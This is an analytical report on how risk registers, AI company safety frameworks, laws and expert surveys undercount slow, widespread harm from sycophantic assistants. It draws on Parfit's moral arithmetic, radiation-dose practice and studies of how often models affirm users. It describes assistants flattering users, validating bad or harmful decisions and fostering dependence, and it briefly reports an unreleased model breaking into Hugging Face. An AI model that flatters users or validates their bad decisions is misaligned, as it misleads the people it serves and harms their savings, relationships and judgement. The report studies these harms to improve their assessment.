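With *p* at 0.05%, this probability passes 80% after about 3,200 conversations, which is enough for likelihood 5, the top category. Users have a billion advice conversations with the assistant a year, or about 1,900 a minute, so Risk A reaches likelihood 5 in under two minutes. Harm during the rest of the year does not affect the score.

An assistant with 2 million conversations a year would cause 1,000 harms at this rate, and one with 2 billion would cause a million. If the reviewer judges severity by the harm to one person, both score 5 × 1 = 5.

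The likelihood score can also fail to reflect improvements. If the team halved the rate at which the assistant validates bad decisions, it would prevent 250,000 harms a year, but the score would stay at 5. To lower it to 4, the team would have to cut the harms from 500,000 a year to fewer than two. Someone whose performance is judged by the score would therefore have a reason to work on something else.

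An organisation can get the number of harms back into the rating in two ways. It can score likelihood as how often the harm happens, as on the logarithmic matrix described earlier, because IEC's definition of likelihood is broad enough to include a frequency over a given period. Or it can keep likelihood as a probability and include the number of victims in severity, as the reviewer who scored 20 did. Doing both would count the same people twice, for example if 500,000 harms a year went into the frequency score and 500,000 victims into the severity score.

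Even the score of 20 would stay the same if the team halved the number of people harmed to 250,000, because that number is still within severity 4. So the register should show the estimated number of harms next to the score.

### Harm that builds up in one user

Risk A's average user has ten advice conversations a year, but some people have far more. The same formula gives each person's chance of at least one harm.

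| Advice conversations in a year | Chance of at least one harm | Likelihood category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 1 |
| 10 (the average user) | 0.5% | 1 |
| 50 (about one a week) | 2.5% | 2 |
| 365 (one a day) | 17% | 2 |

A rating per conversation leaves out how risk builds up with repeated use. Someone who asks for advice every day has roughly a one-in-six chance of harm over the year, even though each of their conversations is as safe as anyone else's.

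The table assumes that what happens in one conversation does not change the chance of harm in the next, which is doubtful for personal advice. A user who has heard for months that his instincts are good might stop checking with anyone else, which would raise the risk. If the chance of harm rose evenly from 0.05% in the first conversation to 0.15% in the fiftieth, the total over 50 conversations would be about 4.9% instead of 2.5%. Or users might get used to the praise and discount it. If the chance fell evenly from 0.05% to zero by the fiftieth conversation, the total would be about 1.2%.

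However, habituation may not protect users. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a conceptual paper on AI sycophancy, suggests that users may grow accustomed to affirmation and reflect less, which would increase the risk. The paper does not measure whether this happens.

The results of one experiment fit neither pattern neatly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to an assistant that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the affirming assistant felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster than it did among people with the neutral one. Their other reactions to each conversation, such as mood and certainty, stayed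 flat or declined slightly.

The affirming assistant did affect its users outside the conversations. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Reviewers reading those conversations one at a time could not have seen this. However, the trial measured attitudes, not losses like those in Risk A. Ibrahim and colleagues also reset the chat history after every conversation, so an assistant that remembers its users might affect them differently.

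More exposure may not mean proportionally more harm. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Hale and Summerfield, 2025) reports four-week trials with 3,534 people, in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to control how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Over time, how much users wanted to continue diverged from how much they enjoyed the conversations, a pattern that can lead to dependence. Users became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking model, not the most extreme one. Relationship-seeking is different from sycophancy, but this result is a reason not to assume that doubling the dose doubles the effect.

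Some users may also face a much higher risk than an average over all users would show. Suppose that only one user in ten can come to harm this way, and that their chance is ten times higher, at 0.5% per conversation. The average over all users is still 0.05%. After 50 conversations, about 2.2% of all users would have come to harm, a little less than in the table, but the figure for the vulnerable tenth would be 22%.

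Some slow harm does not fit the formula. When a woman's grievance against her sister hardens over a year of sympathetic replies, no single conversation causes the damage, so the assessor has no probability per conversation to enter. Developers have a similar problem with users who may hurt themselves or others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes signs of risk that become clear only over time, because they are spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. For harm like this, the assessor has to compare how users fare over a period with how similar people fare with a less agreeable assistant.

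### Whether small harms should be added up

A critic could accept this arithmetic and still reject the total. The 1,370 years in Risk A consist of one day lost by each of about 500,000 people, many of whom don't know that the assistant had anything to do with it. Ranking that above a serious incident may seem a trick of multiplication.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that ignoring such harms is a mistake. In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, he discussed small chances and small effects separately. His example of small chances is a nuclear engineer who disregards any risk of one in a million. Each component in a reactor might have that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. With many components in many reactors, the world would run the risk a million times and fairly soon have a catastrophe. Parfit concluded that we may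 usually ignore a tiny chance, but not if it affects very many people or if we take it very many times. Both exceptions apply to Risk A.

To illustrate small effects, he imagined a thousand wounded men lying thirsty in a desert and a thousand people who each have a pint of water. These people can pour their pints into a cart that will share the water equally among the men. Each pint gives every man a thousandth of a pint, which is too little for him to notice. If unnoticeable benefits don't count, nobody has a reason to pour in their water, and the men stay thirsty.

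One reply is that if nobody can feel a pain change, it has not changed. Parfit answered by considering the pints one at a time. Suppose a hundred people have already poured, so each man will get a tenth of a pint. If none of the remaining 900 pints relieves any pain, then together they relieve none. But a man who drinks a full pint is obviously better off than one who drinks a tenth, so some of those unnoticeable additions must have helped, or at least they must have helped together.

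Parfit made the same point about harm. In his example, a torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and each turn makes the victim's pain imperceptibly worse, until it is severe. No single turn seems wrong. Parfit then changed the example so that each of a thousand torturers turns the switch once on each of a thousand victims. The victims suffer just as much, although no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

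In the book, Parfit allowed for two explanations of what these torturers do wrong: each adds a large total amount of suffering, or each belongs to a group that does. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) decided that the group explanation is never necessary. The difference hardly matters for an AI company, because it supplies all the replies and so cannot say that its contribution is negligible and that others cause the rest.

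The blog post *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) discusses another of his arguments, about repeated decisions. In a community of just over a million people, we can give one person half a million more minutes of life, about a year, or give each of the million others one more minute. The year seems more important. But suppose we face this choice once for each member and always choose the year. Everyone gains half a million minutes once and misses a minute about a million times, so everyone ends up about a year worse off than if we had always chosen the minutes. An organisation that dismisses small harms every time they come up could make all its users worse off in the same way. But the argument depends on everyone bearing an equal share, and sycophancy may well harm some users more than others.

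### The case for limited aggregation

Other philosophers cannot accept some of the conclusions that follow from simply adding up everyone's harms. In T. M. Scanlon's example, electrical equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician at a television station, and he is in great pain. To free him at once, the station would have to interrupt its broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks it should do so however many people are watching. But if we add up the viewers' annoyance, a large enough audience's total would outweigh Jones's pain. Hart points out that this would be true even if each of the other people suffered only a fleeting itch.

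Frances Kamm gives a case with smaller numbers. We can save only one of two people, and if we save the second we can also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm argues that curing the sore throat, though normally worthwhile, is an irrelevant benefit here and should not decide whom we save.

Not all of these philosophers reject adding in general. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgements. The first is that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death. The second is that we should save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. A view that accepts both is a form of limited aggregation.

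*On Limited Aggregation* explains Voorhoeve's principle. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they have to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. Claims compete when we cannot satisfy them all, and a claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. We then add up the relevant claims, giving more weight to the stronger ones, and help the side with the larger sum.

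This principle still lets us rank Risk A above Risk B. A victim of Risk A loses one day and a victim of Risk B loses half a day, so neither harm is too small to count against the other. But suppose Risk A competes for money with a fault that would probably kill one person, who would lose 40 healthy life-years. In a simple sum, Risk A is about 34 times as large. On Voorhoeve's principle, a lost day is probably irrelevant beside a death, so the organisation should fix the fault first, however many users the assistant has.

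Under limited aggregation, two groups may each lose when we compare them separately with their rivals, yet win when we combine the two groups on one side and their rivals on the other. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, which responds to an argument by the philosopher Horton and concedes part of it, calls this result unavoidable but not devastating. Someone who applies limited aggregation to a risk register can therefore get a different priority by considering two decisions together, so an organisation that splits its risks into many entries can't expect the theory to remove that problem.

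### Small harms to everyone and small chances of serious harm

The same expected harm can be spread across users in very different ways. An assistant that takes one minute of healthy life from each of its 100 million users causes a total loss of about 190 healthy life-years, though no user loses much. If it instead took nearly two healthy years from one user in a million and left the rest unharmed, the total would still be about 190 years, but 100 people would have suffered a serious loss.

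The moral objection is strong in the first situation and weak in the second. Parfit himself wrote that it is plausible to say that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but not that a very small chance is no chance. A defender of limited aggregation could reply that each user in the second situation faces only a tiny risk today and so has only a weak claim. This seems a poor reason for an organisation to ignore the risk, since it can be practically certain that some of its users will suffer badly, even if it doesn't know which ones.

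Risk A, as described, is a small chance of a modest harm. But the one healthy day lost could be an average. The same 500,000 days might mean that 5,000 people each lose 100 days while everyone else recovers immediately, and a critic who dismisses the loss of one day may take the loss of 100 seriously.

Experiments also often leave open how a harm is spread across users. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the affirming assistant reduced average satisfaction with social life by 0.19 points. The averages alone don't show whether satisfaction fell by about that much for every user or by nearly two points for one in ten.

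The register should therefore give the size of the harm per person, the expected number of serious cases and the total. A director who rejects adding up trivial harms can then ignore them and still see the serious cases. If the entry gives only a total, the director has to accept or reject the whole figure.

### What radiation protection adds up, and what it doesn't

The critic may also object on statistical grounds, accepting that a large total would matter but doubting that anyone knows it. Specialists in radiation protection have dealt with this problem for decades. Shrader-Frechette (1987) connected it with Parfit's question in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*. The paper notes that, besides the deaths and illnesses after the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, many people suffered supposedly imperceptible but slightly harmful effects.

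Radiation specialists measure a person's exposure as an effective dose, in sieverts, which accounts for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of different organs. They add up the doses of everyone exposed to get the collective effective dose. This is 100 person-sieverts whether 1,000 people each receive 0.1 sievert or 10 million people each receive 0.00001 sievert.

ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) puts the combined harm from cancer and heritable effects at about 5% per sievert, assuming that risk stays proportional to dose even at low doses. Multiplying that rate by each group's collective dose would give about five cases in both groups. But the commission, whose recommendations underlie most national radiation rules, advises against this calculation for the second group. It considers collective dose unsuitable for projecting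 risks and specifically warns against using it to calculate cancer deaths from trivial individual doses.

This calculation can go wrong because it assumes that risk is proportional to dose. If the risk at a very low dose is slightly less than proportional, or if doses below some threshold have no effect, some or all of the five cases in the large group don't exist. Multiplying by 10 million turns a tiny error in each person's risk into a large error in the total. This doesn't imply that five deaths among 10 million people would matter less than five among 1,000.

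Parfit's desert example avoids the problem because he stipulates that every pint does the same amount of good. In his 1988 draft he noted that this need not hold elsewhere. Once the water cart is full, an extra pint spills, and in other cases each further act may have a smaller effect than the one before. Whether sycophancy has such a threshold is a factual question. A few compliments a week may have no effect on a user.

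ICRP still recommends using collective dose to compare technologies and protection procedures, and ICRP (2021) described it as a valuable tool for optimising protection. A comparison is safer than a forecast because the same assumption applies to both options. If one procedure exposes the same kind of workers to half the collective dose of another, it is probably better even if the 5% is wrong. The commission also limits the dose to any individual in planned situations other than medical treatment, so a low total cannot justify a high dose to a few people.

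A company could treat sycophancy similarly, using the estimated total to compare two versions of its assistant and setting a separate limit on the risk to its heaviest or most vulnerable users. It should be much more careful about announcing that the assistant harmed 500,000 people last year.

In Risk A, the 1% of validations that cause harm corresponds to the 5% per sievert. Suppose a team estimated that 1% from conversations about savings and divorce, then applied it to all 50 million validations, including those about haircuts and dinner plans. The real share might be far lower. At 0.1%, people would lose 50,000 healthy days a year to Risk A, the same as to the breach, and at 0.01% they would lose ten times as many to the breach as to Risk A. The ranking depends on whether the share is above or below 0.1%, so the team should record in the entry where the 1% came from and which conversations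 it covers.

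## Where company frameworks, laws and expert surveys lose these harms

A slow, widespread harm can also be left out of a rating system before anyone chooses a score. A company may exclude the harm when it decides which risks to assess, or use a severity scale with no place for it. Readers need to know whether the harm was out of scope or misrated. If a policy covers only catastrophes, its omission of sycophancy is not evidence of how much harm sycophancy does. A company misrates the harm if it assesses it with a method that lowers the score for slow harms or ignores the number of victims.

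A document is justified in limiting its scope if another process covers what it leaves out. The UK government, for example, analyses chronic risks separately from acute ones.

### Five criteria for tracking a risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm and the safeguards they require. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A risk must meet five criteria to be tracked. The table applies these criteria to Risk A, the assistant that validates bad decisions.

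| Criterion | What it requires | Does Risk A meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | A causal pathway from the capability to severe harm | Doubtful, since the known pathways lead to many small harms |
| **Measurable** | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Doubtful, since most tests count agreeing replies and not the losses that follow |
| **Severe** | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No |
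| **Net new** | An outcome that nobody could achieve with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost | Arguable, since flatterers are nothing new but one that advises 100 million people is |
| **Instantaneous or irremediable** | Harm that people feel immediately, or that no feasible measure can prevent once the outcome has occurred | No |

Risk A is too small to qualify even if we count it correctly. At 40 healthy life-years per death, its yearly harm is equivalent to about 34 deaths, and a thousand deaths would be 29 times that.

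A much larger version of Risk A would still fail the last criterion. Suppose an assistant did a hundred times as much harm, equivalent to about 3,400 deaths a year. That would be comparable in size to what OpenAI calls severe, although OpenAI counts deaths and grave injuries rather than lost days. But the harm would build up over the year, and the company could reduce it by retraining the assistant, so it would be neither instantaneous nor irremediable.

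The criterion has a sensible purpose. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, the release cannot be undone, so safeguards must be in place beforehand. With a slow harm, the company has time to notice the problem and correct the model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. But this only works if someone is measuring the harm. Users noticed that update because the flattery was obvious. A small rise in how often an assistant endorses bad decisions could go unnoticed for years, and retraining the model would not restore the savings people had lost through those decisions.

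The second criterion creates a similar difficulty. If nobody can measure a harm well, a company may not track it and may then have little reason to develop a better measure. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list of research categories, which could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the five criteria. Its five entries include nuclear and radiological threats and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, but none concerns the effects of ordinary conversations on users. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* likewise sets aside some potentially catastrophic outcomes for further research until the company can measure them rigorously.

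OpenAI explains in a footnote that it deliberately set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. The company does test its models for emotional reliance, and its *Safety* news page lists a community safety report and new protections for teenagers from October 2026. Anthropic has also published sycophancy results in the reports that accompany its models, separately from its policy on catastrophic risk.

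Sycophancy is therefore outside the framework's scope, not rated low by it. Borrowing the framework's categories for a different purpose can still lead to a misrating. For example, a bank that offers customers a chatbot might fill its own register from OpenAI's three tracked areas and wrongly conclude that it has covered the main risks of AI.

The reply is also incomplete. Protections for teenagers may well reduce harm, but unless the company estimates how much harm remains across all users, its leadership can't compare sycophancy with the risks in the framework.

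The five criteria may change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The reasons were that one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that its upcoming model Astra appeared to be reaching the critical threshold for cyber capability. Both concern acute risks, so they give little reason to expect a rule for slow ones. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify the new model. Anyone who cites the criteria should check that they are still in force.

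### More than 50 deaths, but from a single incident

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It sets a much lower threshold, covering risks that include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident".

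For sycophancy, the single-incident condition is a bigger obstacle than the number of deaths. Suppose an assistant's habit of agreeing contributed to 60 suicides in a year, each after a different user's conversations. The total is above 50, but each incident has only one victim, as would also be true with 6,000 suicides. A cyberattack on a hospital network that killed 51 patients would meet the threshold.

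The condition comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which counts serious injuries as well as deaths towards the 50. The law also limits catastrophic risk to incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Sycophancy is none of these, so it would be outside the definition even if one conversation harmed more than 50 people.

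The EU AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly. The risk must be able to spread at scale, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

| | How large the harm must be | Main obstacle for a slow, diffuse harm |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework** | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Must be instantaneous or irremediable |
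| **California's law** | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Must come from a single incident of a listed kind |
| **EU AI Act, systemic risk** | A significant impact on the EU market, with no figure | Must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models |

The EU definition suits diffuse harm best, since it mentions reach and sets no minimum harm per incident. A lawyer could still argue that sycophancy does not qualify because small, older models flatter their users too. One could reply that only the most capable assistants are persuasive or popular enough to do such widespread damage.

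California's narrower rule is defensible on practical grounds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Investigators can establish what happened in one cyberattack far more easily than they can work out how much an assistant contributed to a year's divorces. A law with penalties probably needs events that someone can investigate. An internal risk register doesn't, so a company that copies the legal threshold into its register loses information for no benefit.

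### A category with no estimate

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, names four systemic risks to assess, and OpenAI's document covers the same four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the closest to sycophancy, but OpenAI describes it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. That description doesn't fit an assistant that praises a man's loyalty as he puts his savings into a friend's restaurant, because the assistant has no strategy and isn't part of a campaign. Google DeepMind added a similar category to its own framework in September 2025, but it covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in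 high-stakes situations, and most sycophancy involves no misuse.

OpenAI does not estimate severity or probability even for harms that do count as harmful manipulation. It estimates both for the other three risks and describes three tiers of capability for each. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation and describes its approach there as exploratory. It believes that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing a model beforehand.

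Monitoring is reasonable for a diffuse harm, because the total harm depends on how many people use the product and what they ask. But the company still has to decide what to count and what level would make it act, which requires at least a rough estimate. Until it has one, the harm should be marked "not estimated" in a register, because an empty cell can easily turn into a zero when somebody sorts the column.

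Other companies' frameworks have similar gaps. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks, because they concentrated on predefined categories such as weapons and cyberattacks.

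These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, not what they do. The evaluation is also about catastrophic risk, so a company could score 100% without assessing sycophancy. The result on unidentified risks is still relevant, because a company that looks only at a fixed list of sudden dangers is unlikely to notice that a slow one has become large.

### A formula that marks slow harms down

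One of the 12 frameworks belongs to the chip company NVIDIA, which also releases AI models. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how it scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency is scored from 1 to 4, and every other factor is scored 0.5, 1 or 2. An instantaneous hazard gets 2 for speed of onset, a rapid one gets 1, and a "gradual / cumulative" one gets 0.5.

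NVIDIA calls the first bracket of its formula severity, so a hazard is severe if it lasts a long time and starts suddenly. The formula has no factor for how badly each person suffers or how many people do. A localised hazard scores lower than a random one, but this rating is part of predictability and doesn't distinguish between a thousand victims and a million.

Here is one way to score the two invented risks. The categories are broad, so another assessor might choose differently.

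| | Risk A: validating bad decisions | Risk B: data breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequency** | High, 4 | Low, 2 |
| **Duration** | Intermittent, 1 | Permanent, 2 |
| **Speed of onset** | Gradual or cumulative, 0.5 | Instantaneous, 2 |
| **Detectability** | Hard to detect, 1 | Hard to detect, 1 |
| **Predictability** | Uniform, 1 | Random, 2 |
| **Score** | 4 × 1.5 × 2 = 12 | 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 |

The breach scores twice as high as Risk A, although its expected harm is a tenth as large. With an instantaneous onset, Risk A would also score 24, so its slowness alone halves its score. For gradual hazards in general, the reduction is between 37.5% and 60% depending on duration, and none can score more than 40 out of 64.

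An assessor could reverse the order by judging Risk A more harshly. If the assessor rates its effects as permanent and coming from a latent fault, it scores 4 × 2.5 × 3 = 30. But the assessor would then be changing the other answers to compensate for the formula, and a colleague who answered the same questions literally would get a different ranking.

NVIDIA has a reason for including speed of onset. Slowing down a harmful automated process gives people time to intervene, so the company counts such measures as mitigation. Its worked example is a model that could spread disinformation. The team blocks toxic prompts, limits how fast users can send requests and adds a hidden watermark to the output, and the score falls from 49 to 5. (The 49 must be illustrative, because no combination of the formula's values produces it.)

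Time is useful only if somebody notices the problem and acts. A slow leak that nobody notices can lose more water than a burst pipe that someone repairs the same day. Yet the formula gives a gradual harm the full reduction in severity even when the harm is hard to detect. A team could also lower the score by spreading the same total damage over a longer period.

Unlike OpenAI, NVIDIA can't defend this result by saying that these harms are outside its framework's scope. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that NVIDIA's framework emphasises risks in particular domains and does not focus solely on catastrophes. NVIDIA's method has a category for cumulative hazards, so it is meant to rate them, but it rates them too low.

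The company could fix this fairly simply by replacing speed of onset in its severity formula with the harm per person and the number of people affected. It could then use speed of onset to decide how quickly a team must be able to respond.

### An expert survey with no column for dependence

Organisations without their own data may turn to expert opinion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

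One of the 24 risks, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers people who trust or rely on AI systems too much and become emotionally or materially dependent on them. Its definition also mentions weaker social ties. It ranked 8th when the experts each chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th by average severity.

To rate severity, each expert divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The researchers defined the levels separately for ten types of harm. One type covers deaths and injuries, and four cover losses of money, property, infrastructure and the natural environment. The other five cover offensive or malicious content, discrimination, and harm to people's rights, democracy and privacy.

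The scale published by Saeri and colleagues has no column for psychological harm, dependence or damage to relationships. Their definitions mention wellbeing among the intangible harms, but it has no column either. An expert who expected millions of people to become lonelier would have had to record this under another heading, perhaps rights, or leave it out.

The survey also lacked a column for the welfare of AI systems. Saeri and colleagues told experts to adapt the human rights column, and several found this difficult. The researchers therefore left AI welfare, but not overreliance, out of their main figures. They also warned against reading AI welfare's low rating as a judgement that it is unimportant.

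The existing columns treat widespread harm inconsistently. The privacy column counts people, so a breach that affects more than a million is severe. The physical column counts deaths but not injuries. Any number of moderate or severe injuries is "minor" if nobody dies, so, read literally, the scale puts a million broken legs one level below a single death. The rating for financial loss depends on whether the expert considers the total or one person's loss. If each of the 500,000 people harmed by Risk A every year also lost $1,000, the total over five years would be $2.5 billion, which is severe, but an expert who pictured one of those people would rate the $1,000 loss negligible.

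MIT FutureTech's website for the project gives the question as how likely each level of harm is "to occur from" the risk. This wording suggests, but doesn't make explicit, that experts should add up the harm to all victims. The site also shows that experts who expected several types of harm were told to use the highest level. A risk that does moderate damage across six types of harm therefore scores no higher than one that does moderate damage in only one.

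The missing column may explain part of the gap between 8th and 20th place, but different groups of people answered the two questions. All the experts chose their top concerns from the full list, but they rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 111 said they knew about overreliance. Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations. Risks outside a person's own field may seem more striking, in which case the specialists are right and everyone else is too worried. Alternatively, experts may care about things that the severity scale does not fully capture.

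The published figures don't settle this, but the data are public, so someone could check how often the 111 specialists put overreliance among their own top three. If they did so about as often as everyone else, the scale would be the more likely explanation. A better test would repeat the severity question with a column for psychological harm.

The two questions also measure different things. A risk can reach 8th place because a minority of experts feel strongly about it, even if most would put it near the bottom. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it easier to imagine severe outcomes for security risks than for gradual social changes. That would lower the ratings of slow harms even with perfect columns.

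Averaging the severity levels also undervalues risks with a small chance of disaster. If an expert gives a risk a 90% chance of being negligible and a 10% chance of being catastrophic, its average level is 1.4, which is lower than the 2 for a risk that is certain to be minor. Yet the first risk has an expected loss of at least $10 billion, because a catastrophe starts at $100 billion, while the second has an expected loss of at most $1 million. Correcting this distortion might leave overreliance even lower in the ranking.

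The experts ranked overreliance 20th, but they gave all 24 risks, including this one, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe here means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These probabilities are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues warn that their panelists specialize in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Still, anyone who cites the low rank as expert evidence should also cite the 5% figure.

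The ranking has a more basic limitation for sycophancy because the behaviour belongs to several of the 24 categories. An assistant that abandons a correct answer when the user objects is producing false information, which ranked 5th by severity. One that confirms whatever each user already believes contributes to the loss of a shared reality, which 21.6% of the experts put among their top three concerns. Emotional dependence on an agreeable assistant is overreliance. A risk team using this survey could justify ranking sycophancy 5th or 20th, depending on which form it considered.

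## What the evidence on sycophancy can and cannot tell a risk assessor

To rate Risk A, the assistant that validates bad decisions, an assessor needs to know how often assistants wrongly side with their users, what this does to people and which people it affects. Researchers have now measured some of this, so the assessor doesn't have to depend on expert opinion alone. But most studies cover only one of these questions, and almost none follows people as far as an actual loss, such as spent savings or a broken friendship.

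### How often assistants side with the user in tests

The best-known measurement comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026). The researchers gave 11 models three sets of messages: 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 forum posts by people whom other readers had blamed for a conflict, and 6,560 statements describing harmful or irresponsible acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. They counted how often each model affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

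Cheng and colleagues write that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Secondary reports leave it unclear whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeats the 49% figure but also puts the models 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. From a base of 39%, a relative increase of 49% gives a rate of 58%, while an increase of 49 percentage points gives 88%.

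The figure of 49 is in percentage points. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, list the counts for the general advice questions. Among replies that took a clear position, people affirmed the user in 39% and the models in 77% to 94%, averaging 87%. The models' average is 48 points above the human rate, and more than twice as high. The 49 appears to be the average of the results on the three sets of messages, which were 48, 51 and 47.

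Even the 87% is easy to misuse, because it leaves out most of the replies. The researchers had GPT-4o label every reply and kept only those that explicitly affirmed the user's action or explicitly did not affirm it. They dropped the rest because human labellers often disagreed about which replies were neutral and which affirmed the user implicitly. On the advice questions, this removed 57% to 86% of replies, depending on the model, so the rates are much lower if every reply is counted.

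| | Share affirming, clear replies only | Share explicitly affirming, all replies |
|---|---|---|
| **People, advice questions** | 39% | 12% |
| **Average of 11 models, advice questions** | 87% | 25% |
| **GPT-5, advice questions** | 91% | 39% |
| **GPT-5, harmful or irresponsible acts** | 57% | 4% |

The average model still affirmed users twice as often as people did, but the gap shrank from 48 points to 13, and two small models affirmed users no more often than people did. The figures in the right-hand column are minimums, because a model also affirms a user when it helps with a doubtful plan without questioning it.

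For Risk A, the assessor needs the share of advice conversations in which the assistant validates a bad decision. The general advice questions can't supply this, because nobody judged whether each user deserved support. The forum posts are more useful, because readers had judged every poster in the set to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average, and The Decoder gives a range from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. To apply the average to real conversations, the assessor also has to know what share of real users are in the wrong, which Cheng and colleagues did not measure. If one in ten were in the wrong, an average model would wrongly validate about 5% of conversations, which is the figure in Risk A.

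The human comparison is also limited because the replies to the advice questions came from newspaper columnists and the writers of the most popular forum answers, who may be blunter than a friend would be. The researchers ran the tests between March and August 2025, so the models are old. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across model generations but has not disappeared. An assessor should therefore look for test results on the model the organisation uses, and treat the 2025 figures as a rough guide to how widely models differ.

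### How often it happens in real conversations

Researchers choose the questions in a test, and real users may ask very different ones. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe.

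| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distorted beliefs** | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| **Distorted value judgements** | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| **Distorted actions** | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The first row is the closest to sycophancy. In a mild case, Claude flatters the user or lets a small factual error pass; in a moderate one, it validates a questionable belief; and in a severe one, it confirms a delusion or makes something up. Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude could distort beliefs. The other two rows mostly cover users who hand over their decisions, for example by asking for the exact words of a message to a partner, so adding the three rows would overstate how common sycophancy is.

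Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rate depends heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. An assessor would therefore underestimate the rate for an advice product by using the overall average, and greatly overestimate it for a coding tool by using the relationship rate.

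The ratings are also less precise than they look. More than 95% of those the researchers checked were within one level of the human label, but even one-level errors can distort the counts when one level is much more common than the next. Moderate cases of distorted beliefs are about five times as common as severe ones, so if the model wrongly rated one moderate case in twenty as severe, more than a quarter of the reported severe cases would be mistakes.

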